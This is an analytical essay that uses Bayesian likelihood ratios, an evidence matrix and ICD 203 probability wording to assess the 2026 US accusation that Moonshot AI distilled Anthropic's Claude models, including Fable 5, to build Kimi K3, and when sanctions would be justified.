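On 22 July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, wrote on X that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3. According to CyberScoop, he also did not say how the government knew. Much of the argument that followed was about dates.

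| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 23 February | Anthropic accuses Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models |
| 23 April | Kratsios warns in a memo of "industrial-scale" Chinese distillation |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 |
| 12 June | Anthropic withdraws Fable 5 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |
| 16 July | Moonshot releases K3 |
| 22 July | Kratsios accuses Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 |
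| 27 July | China's Ministry of Commerce rejects the accusation |
| 8 September | Three US security agencies publish a joint advisory on distillation |
| September | Anthropic publishes a second, longer account of distillation by Chinese laboratories |
| 30 September | OpenAI accuses Moonshot of wide-scale distillation |

The Commerce Department used export controls to force the June withdrawal, as Lawfare recounts in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The withdrawal had nothing to do with Moonshot. Kratsios's memo, described in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), shows that he held his general view of Chinese laboratories before either Fable 5 or K3 was available.

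### What each side has put forward

Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Trade Representative Jamieson Greer and Jacob Helberg of the State Department soon made claims similar to Kratsios's. Unless these three had information of their own, an analyst should count all four officials as one source, like the newspaper, the news agency and the senator in the Brook example.

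Bessent also pointed to watermarks, hidden patterns that a developer puts in a model's outputs to recognise them later. A watermark could be excellent evidence, for the same reason that a meaningless string planted in secret code would be. To estimate its likelihood ratio, an analyst would need to know which model's watermark it was and how often the test finds it in models that never saw that model's outputs. Until outsiders can repeat such a test, the claim adds little to the other official statements.

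The best-known reply from inside Moonshot was not a company statement but a sarcastic post by an employee, Randy Xian, which Shen quotes: "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Two American researchers also questioned the timing. Braden Hancock, a co-founder of the start-up Snorkel AI, said there was not enough time after 1 July to distil that much data, train a model and release it (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI also doubted that Moonshot could have done it so quickly.

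According to Deutsche Welle, China's Ministry of Commerce said that the accusation lacked a factual basis, that Washington was applying a double standard, and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. Even if the last claim is true, it doesn't show how Moonshot built K3. A government would probably defend a leading national company whether or not the company was guilty, so the denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1.

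Anthropic has published the most detailed evidence. In February it attributed more than 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot, on the grounds that data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The requests concentrated on coding, data analysis, computer vision and agentic work, in which a model uses software tools to carry out a task. Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), attributes to Moonshot over 23 million more exchanges between May and July.

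The September report also says that Moonshot silently passed some of its customers' requests to Claude, almost 300,000 of them in one ten-day period, and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. Anthropic says that Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its own models. Since some of the 23 million exchanges served customers, and Moonshot may never have trained on them, the total is not a count of training examples.

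The NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA issued the advisory of 8 September. According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory alleges that Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, to train K3 and the earlier Kimi K2. It also calls distillation the core of the Chinese companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the advisory as a deliberate attack on China's AI development.

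OpenAI was slower to accuse Moonshot. In July its co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from GPT, according to Axios. Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* that by 30 September the company was alleging that Moonshot had used wide-scale distillation to improve its models. Brockman's earlier caution makes the accusation a little more credible, because OpenAI did not join in when the White House spoke.

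### The two-week argument

Hancock and Xian count from Fable's return on 1 July, which leaves 15 days before K3's release, far too short a time to train a model of K3's size from scratch. But Fable had also been available for about three days in June, so Moonshot could have had some of its outputs 37 days before the release.

Three days may be enough to collect a useful amount of training data. Anthropic's figure of 23 million exchanges over three months averages about 250,000 a day, or 750,000 in three days. That is close to the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its small distilled models. No public evidence shows that Moonshot sent Fable that many requests in June, but the time available does not rule it out.

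Moonshot also could have added Fable's outputs late in K3's training. A laboratory first trains a base model on an enormous amount of text, which takes months, and then fine-tunes it on a much smaller set of examples, which could have included outputs collected in June. The timing is therefore strong evidence against Moonshot having built all of K3 from Fable, but much weaker evidence against it having used Fable's outputs in fine-tuning.

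The argument that Fable came too late does not apply to other Claude models. Anthropic had detected Moonshot's requests before Fable existed, and says that the great majority of the customer requests Moonshot passed on in the ten-day period went to Opus, an older and less expensive line of Claude models. Showing that Fable came too late would answer Kratsios's specific claim, but it would not weaken the broader claim that K3 drew on Claude.

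### Did Fable contribute?

Kratsios named Fable, so an analyst should assess that claim separately. The most informative evidence may be that Anthropic's September report mentions Opus but not Fable in its account of Moonshot's conduct. The report says that only one of the misuse cases it covers involved Fable or the more powerful Mythos models, and that this was a distillation case. The only attempt on Fable it describes is by another Chinese company, Zhipu.

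Anthropic runs Fable and can search its records, so one would expect it to report a large Moonshot campaign against its best model. But it had a reason not to disclose one, because the report presents Fable's safeguards as stronger than those of other models. Moonshot could also have obtained Fable's outputs from someone else, and the government may have sources that Anthropic lacks.

Suppose the analyst starts at 50 percent that Fable's outputs made a noticeable difference to K3. The likelihood ratios here, and in the rest of the assessment, are illustrative guesses:

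| Evidence | Likelihood ratio for a contribution from Fable |
|---|---|
| K3 came out 37 days after Fable's first release | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Anthropic's report does not connect Moonshot with Fable | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| Officials and the advisory say that Moonshot used Fable | 2 to 5 |
| **All three multiplied** | **0.18 to 2.1** |

The result ranges from 15 to 68 percent, so the public evidence can neither support nor reject the most widely reported version of the accusation.

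The advisory's wording is a reason not to give the official claims a higher ratio. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises the advisory as saying that DeepSeek used its campaign to train V3 and R1, and lists GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the campaign's targets. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out in the summer of 2025, months after DeepSeek first released V3 and R1. The statement may still be accurate, because DeepSeek later updated both of its models. But an analyst cannot treat such a list as a record of which American model was used to train which Chinese one, and the same caution applies to "Fable 5 to train K3", which comes from the same document.

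### Four hypotheses and a matrix

The broader question is how much K3 owes to any American model. The hypotheses below use the same bands as those for R1. They concern K3's improvement over Moonshot's K2 models in coding and agentic work, the skills that Anthropic says Moonshot targeted:

- **No contribution:** Moonshot did not distil American models for K3, or doing so made no noticeable difference.
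- **Minor contribution:** distillation accounts for a noticeable part of the improvement, but less than half.
- **Main contribution:** distillation accounts for at least half of the improvement.
- **Stolen weights or code:** Moonshot used an American laboratory's stolen weights or code to build K3, whatever else it did.

The first three hypotheses exclude any use of stolen weights or code, so only one of the four can be true. A full investigation would include a separate list for stolen material, but there is too little public evidence about it in this case to fill one.

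The matrix uses the same marks as the one for Brook, with an added column for the original source.

| Evidence | Original source | No contribution | Minor | Main | Stolen weights or code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 3.4 million exchanges by February | Anthropic's records | I | C | C | C |
| 2. 23 million exchanges from May to July, some of them used for training | Anthropic's records | I | C | C | C |
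| 3. Officials say that K3 was distilled from Fable | Undisclosed government information | I | C | C | C |
| 4. The advisory says that Moonshot distilled 18 American models for K2 and K3 | The agencies, partly from company disclosures | I | C | C | C |
| 5. OpenAI accuses Moonshot of distillation | Presumably OpenAI's records | I | C | C | C |
| 6. K3 is about three times as large as K2 and has new design features | Moonshot | C | C | I | C |
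| 7. The accusers describe distillation and no theft of weights or code | Anthropic, OpenAI and the agencies | C | C | C | I |
| 8. K3 came out 15 days after Fable's return | Public record | C | C | C | C |
| 9. K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude | Users | C | C | C | C |
| **Number of inconsistencies** | | **5** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

Rows 1 and 2 both come from Anthropic, and part of row 4 probably does too. The advisory's list of the skills Moonshot targeted closely resembles Anthropic's February list, and the advisory repeats Anthropic's observation that MiniMax switched to a new Claude model within 24 hours. Nobody outside the government can tell whether row 3 also came from Anthropic. If the analyst assumes it did and merges the first four rows, "no contribution" has two inconsistencies instead of five. A minor contribution still ranks first, so the ranking does not depend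 on how she treats the shared source.

Row 6 needs explaining. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, or parameters, and uses about 104 billion of them at a time, while the K2 models had about 1 trillion and used 32 billion. Larger models usually perform better if their makers can afford to train them properly, so size alone could explain much of the improvement. The company's technical report, and the innovations that some researchers saw in K3, also suggest that Moonshot's own work contributed. But a laboratory that distils still has to design and train its own model, so neither is evidence that Moonshot did not distil.

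Kratsios unintentionally strengthened this explanation. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kratsios also accused Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and of using more such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". If he is right, Moonshot had more computing power than outsiders thought, and copying from Claude is needed to explain less of K3's quality. Moonshot would then have benefited from a breach of export controls, which is a different offence from copying and calls for a different response.

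Row 9 has almost no diagnostic value, although it looks like a confession. K3 may have picked up the claim from the web, like the DeepSeek models that introduced themselves as built on GPT-4. Moonshot also relayed requests, so some people who thought they were talking to Kimi may have been talking to Claude. Anyone looking for traces of Claude in K3 should therefore download the model and run it on their own computers. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) says that Moonshot planned to release the weights by 27 July.

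The count also shows why the analyst should not stop at the matrix. The hypothesis of stolen weights or code has one inconsistency, the same as a main contribution from distillation and fewer than "no contribution", even though nobody has offered any evidence of a break-in.

### Likelihood ratios and two priors

The likelihood ratios in the next table compare each hypothesis with the hypothesis that distillation made a minor contribution. The table omits rows 8 and 9 because their ratios are close to 1.

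| Evidence | No contribution | Main contribution | Stolen weights or code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's records (rows 1 and 2) | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 |
| OpenAI's accusation, and anything the government learned independently (rows 3 to 5) | 0.5 to 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| K3's size and design (row 6) | 1 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.5 to 1 |
| The accusers describe only distillation (row 7) | 1 | 1 | 0.4 to 0.9 |
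| **Combined range** | **0.05 to 0.27** | **0.3 to 1.6** | **0.1 to 0.9** |
| **Middle value** | **0.12** | **0.7** | **0.3** |

Anthropic's records get the lowest ratio for "no contribution" because a company that collects millions of answers and prepares some of them for training probably expects to benefit. The ratio would be lower, but Anthropic might have attributed some of the traffic wrongly, Moonshot might have tried the data and found it useless, and some of the exchanges from May to July might have been for the model after K3.

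The same records do little to show whether distillation made a main or a minor contribution. Anthropic says its own research found that distillation can deliver significant gains in these skills with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. A main contribution is therefore possible, but a laboratory might collect just as many exchanges and gain less from them.

The analyst then needs a starting point. A sceptical one might assume that most capable laboratories gain little from distillation, even if they try it. A suspicious one might assume that Chinese laboratories depend on it heavily. Neither should base her starting point on the disclosures about Moonshot, because she would then count them twice. The middle values give these percentages, with the range in brackets:

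| Hypothesis | Sceptical: before | Sceptical: after | Suspicious: before | Suspicious: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contribution | 60 | 16 (6–33) | 15 | 2 (1–7) |
| Minor contribution | 30 | 68 (49–84) | 45 | 62 (41–79) |
| Main contribution | 9 | 14 (5–30) | 35 | 34 (16–55) |
| Stolen weights or code | 1 | 1 (0–2) | 5 | 2 (0–7) |
| **Minor or main contribution** | **39** | **83 (66–93)** | **80** | **95 (87–99)** |

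For example, the sceptic's 60 percent for "no contribution" becomes 60 × 0.12, or 7.2. The same multiplication gives 30 for a minor contribution, 6.3 for a main one and 0.3 for stolen material. The four products add up to 43.8, and 7.2 is 16 percent of that. The ranges come from using the ends of the ratios that most favour or most disfavour each hypothesis.

Both analysts conclude that distillation probably made a noticeable difference to K3. The sceptic started at 39 percent and reaches at least 66 percent even if she reads every item in Moonshot's favour. They still disagree about whether distillation was the main source of the improvement. The evidence has done little to bring them together on that question, moving the sceptic from 9 to 14 percent and the suspicious analyst from 35 to 34. If an agency published a single probability that distillation was the main source, the figure would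 mostly reflect the agency's opinion before it saw the evidence.

Anthropic's records matter most. Without them, the sceptic's probability of any noticeable contribution falls from 83 to 46 percent. If she instead removes OpenAI's accusation and the government's claims, it falls only to 77 percent. So the case depends heavily on an interested party's records, and an independent check of them would be more useful than another official statement.

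K3's size is the most important item of evidence for judging whether there was a main contribution. If the analysts ignored it, the sceptic's estimate would rise from 14 to 25 percent and the other analyst's from 34 to 50 percent.

A preliminary, unofficial score on Epoch AI's capabilities index put K3 on the trend line for Chinese models, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. This is mild evidence against newly stolen weights, but the trend may already reflect years of distillation.

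### Stating the result

Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued by the Director of National Intelligence, sets rules for how American intelligence agencies report a judgement like this. It tells analysts to explain how good their sources are, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. It also assigns percentage ranges to probability terms. "Remote" means 1 to 5 percent, "unlikely" 20 to 45, "likely" 55 to 80, "very likely" 80 to 95 and "almost certain" 95 to 99.

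ICD 203 distinguishes the probability that something happened from the analyst's confidence in that estimate, which reflects the strength of its basis, including the quality of the sources and reasoning. An analyst can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads. If she says 50 percent because she knows nothing about a case, her confidence should be low. The directive forbids putting probability and confidence in the same sentence because readers easily confuse "we have high confidence" with "it is very likely".

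In that form, an assessment of K3 might read:

- Moonshot almost certainly collected outputs from Claude models. Confidence is moderate, because Anthropic's account is detailed and OpenAI makes a similar complaint, but no outsider has published a check of either company's records.
- Distillation very likely made a noticeable contribution to K3. Confidence is low, because this depends on one company's records and on guesses about how Moonshot used what it collected.
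- Distillation is unlikely to have been the main source of K3's improvement. Confidence is low, because nobody has published a comparison with a version of K3 trained without the outputs.
- The chance that Moonshot used stolen weights or code is remote. Confidence is low, because outsiders would seldom see signs of such a theft and the estimate mostly repeats the starting assumption.
- The public evidence does not support a useful estimate of whether Fable 5 contributed.

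Each line of this assessment bears on a different decision, though together they don't give a single answer to "was K3 stolen?" The first matters to Anthropic's security staff, and the third to anyone who wants to know how far behind Moonshot would be without American models.

The advisory says that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", but, as SecureWorld notes, it presents no direct evidence that the state directed or coordinated them. Officials who accuse the Chinese government of directing or coordinating the campaigns would be claiming more than their own agencies did.

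### When to act

An official still has to decide whether this is enough to act on. In a post that PC Watch reproduces, Bessent wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to export to. Just Security published a proposal to use the list together with a new sanctions order, in phases of increasing severity.

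The right threshold depends on the cost of each error. Let *p* be the probability that the accusation is true, *F* the cost of punishing an innocent company and *M* the cost of failing to act against a guilty one. Acting has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*, because it is a mistake only if the company is innocent. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Acting is therefore better when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which is the same as:

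*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a false accusation is three times as harmful as a missed case, the threshold is 3 / (3 + 1), or 75 percent. The threshold is 50 percent if the two are equally harmful, and 10 percent if a missed case is nine times as harmful as a false accusation.

At the 75 percent threshold, the evidence does not justify a sanction meant to punish Moonshot for getting most of K3's improvement from American models, because even the suspicious analyst's highest estimate for that is 55 percent. A sanction for any noticeable contribution would meet the threshold on both analysts' middle estimates, 83 and 95 percent, but not on the sceptic's lowest, 66 percent. The official therefore has to decide what the sanction is for before she can tell whether the evidence is enough. If it is for using fraudulent accounts, she doesn't need to know what the outputs contributed to K3.

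The formula unrealistically treats action against a guilty company as having no downside. Deutsche Welle reports that the Chinese ministry threatened to take all necessary measures against any action that substantially harmed China's interests. Retaliation would come whether or not the accusation was true. If *R* is the harm from retaliation, the threshold becomes (*F* + *R*) / (*F* + *M*). With *F* at 3, *M* at 1 and *R* at 0.5, the threshold rises from 75 to 87.5 percent, and the sceptic's middle value no longer meets it.

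Milder responses need less evidence. If Anthropic closes a suspicious account by mistake, it loses a customer who can appeal, so it can reasonably act on a much lower probability of guilt than the Treasury can. But mild responses can still do hidden harm. The advisory suggests that companies quietly give worse answers to users they suspect of distillation. The Next Web points out that an innocent customer has no way of knowing this is happening. She therefore cannot complain, and the company will probably underestimate how often it makes this mistake.

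A false or exaggerated accusation can also lead to the wrong remedy. If K3 improved mainly because Moonshot trained a bigger model on restricted chips, stopping distillation will not prevent another unexpected improvement.

### What would change the judgement

Some of the missing evidence would be easy to produce. Anthropic could publish the number and dates of the requests to Fable 5 alone that it attributes to Moonshot. A large number between 9 and 12 June would make a contribution from Fable much more believable and would answer most of the two-week argument. If Anthropic confirmed it had found none, the government would need to explain where its information came from.

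Moonshot could show an independent examiner its fine-tuning data and dated checkpoints of K3. A checkpoint from before 9 June that already coded as well as the released model would rule out Fable, but not Opus, as the source of that skill, so the examiner would still need to see the fine-tuning data.

Once K3's weights are public, Anthropic can compare them with its own. A close match would overturn the judgement that theft of weights is a remote possibility. If the weights don't match, K3 is not a lightly altered copy, but its developers could still have used stolen weights to produce unlimited training data for it.

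How much Claude's outputs contributed to K3 is the hardest thing to establish. The best outside test would be to train two versions of a base model with no known exposure to Claude, one with Claude's outputs and one without, and measure the difference. If Claude's outputs accounted for more than half of the gain at several model sizes, they would look much more likely to have been a main contributor to K3, though the result would still be only indirect evidence about K3.

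Later models have not shown whether Moonshot depended on Claude. Its next model, K3.1 Pro, stayed close to the leaders after Anthropic tightened its safeguards, but Moonshot had allegedly switched to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra by then. An analyst would need to see how Moonshot's models perform when both companies block access at the same time.
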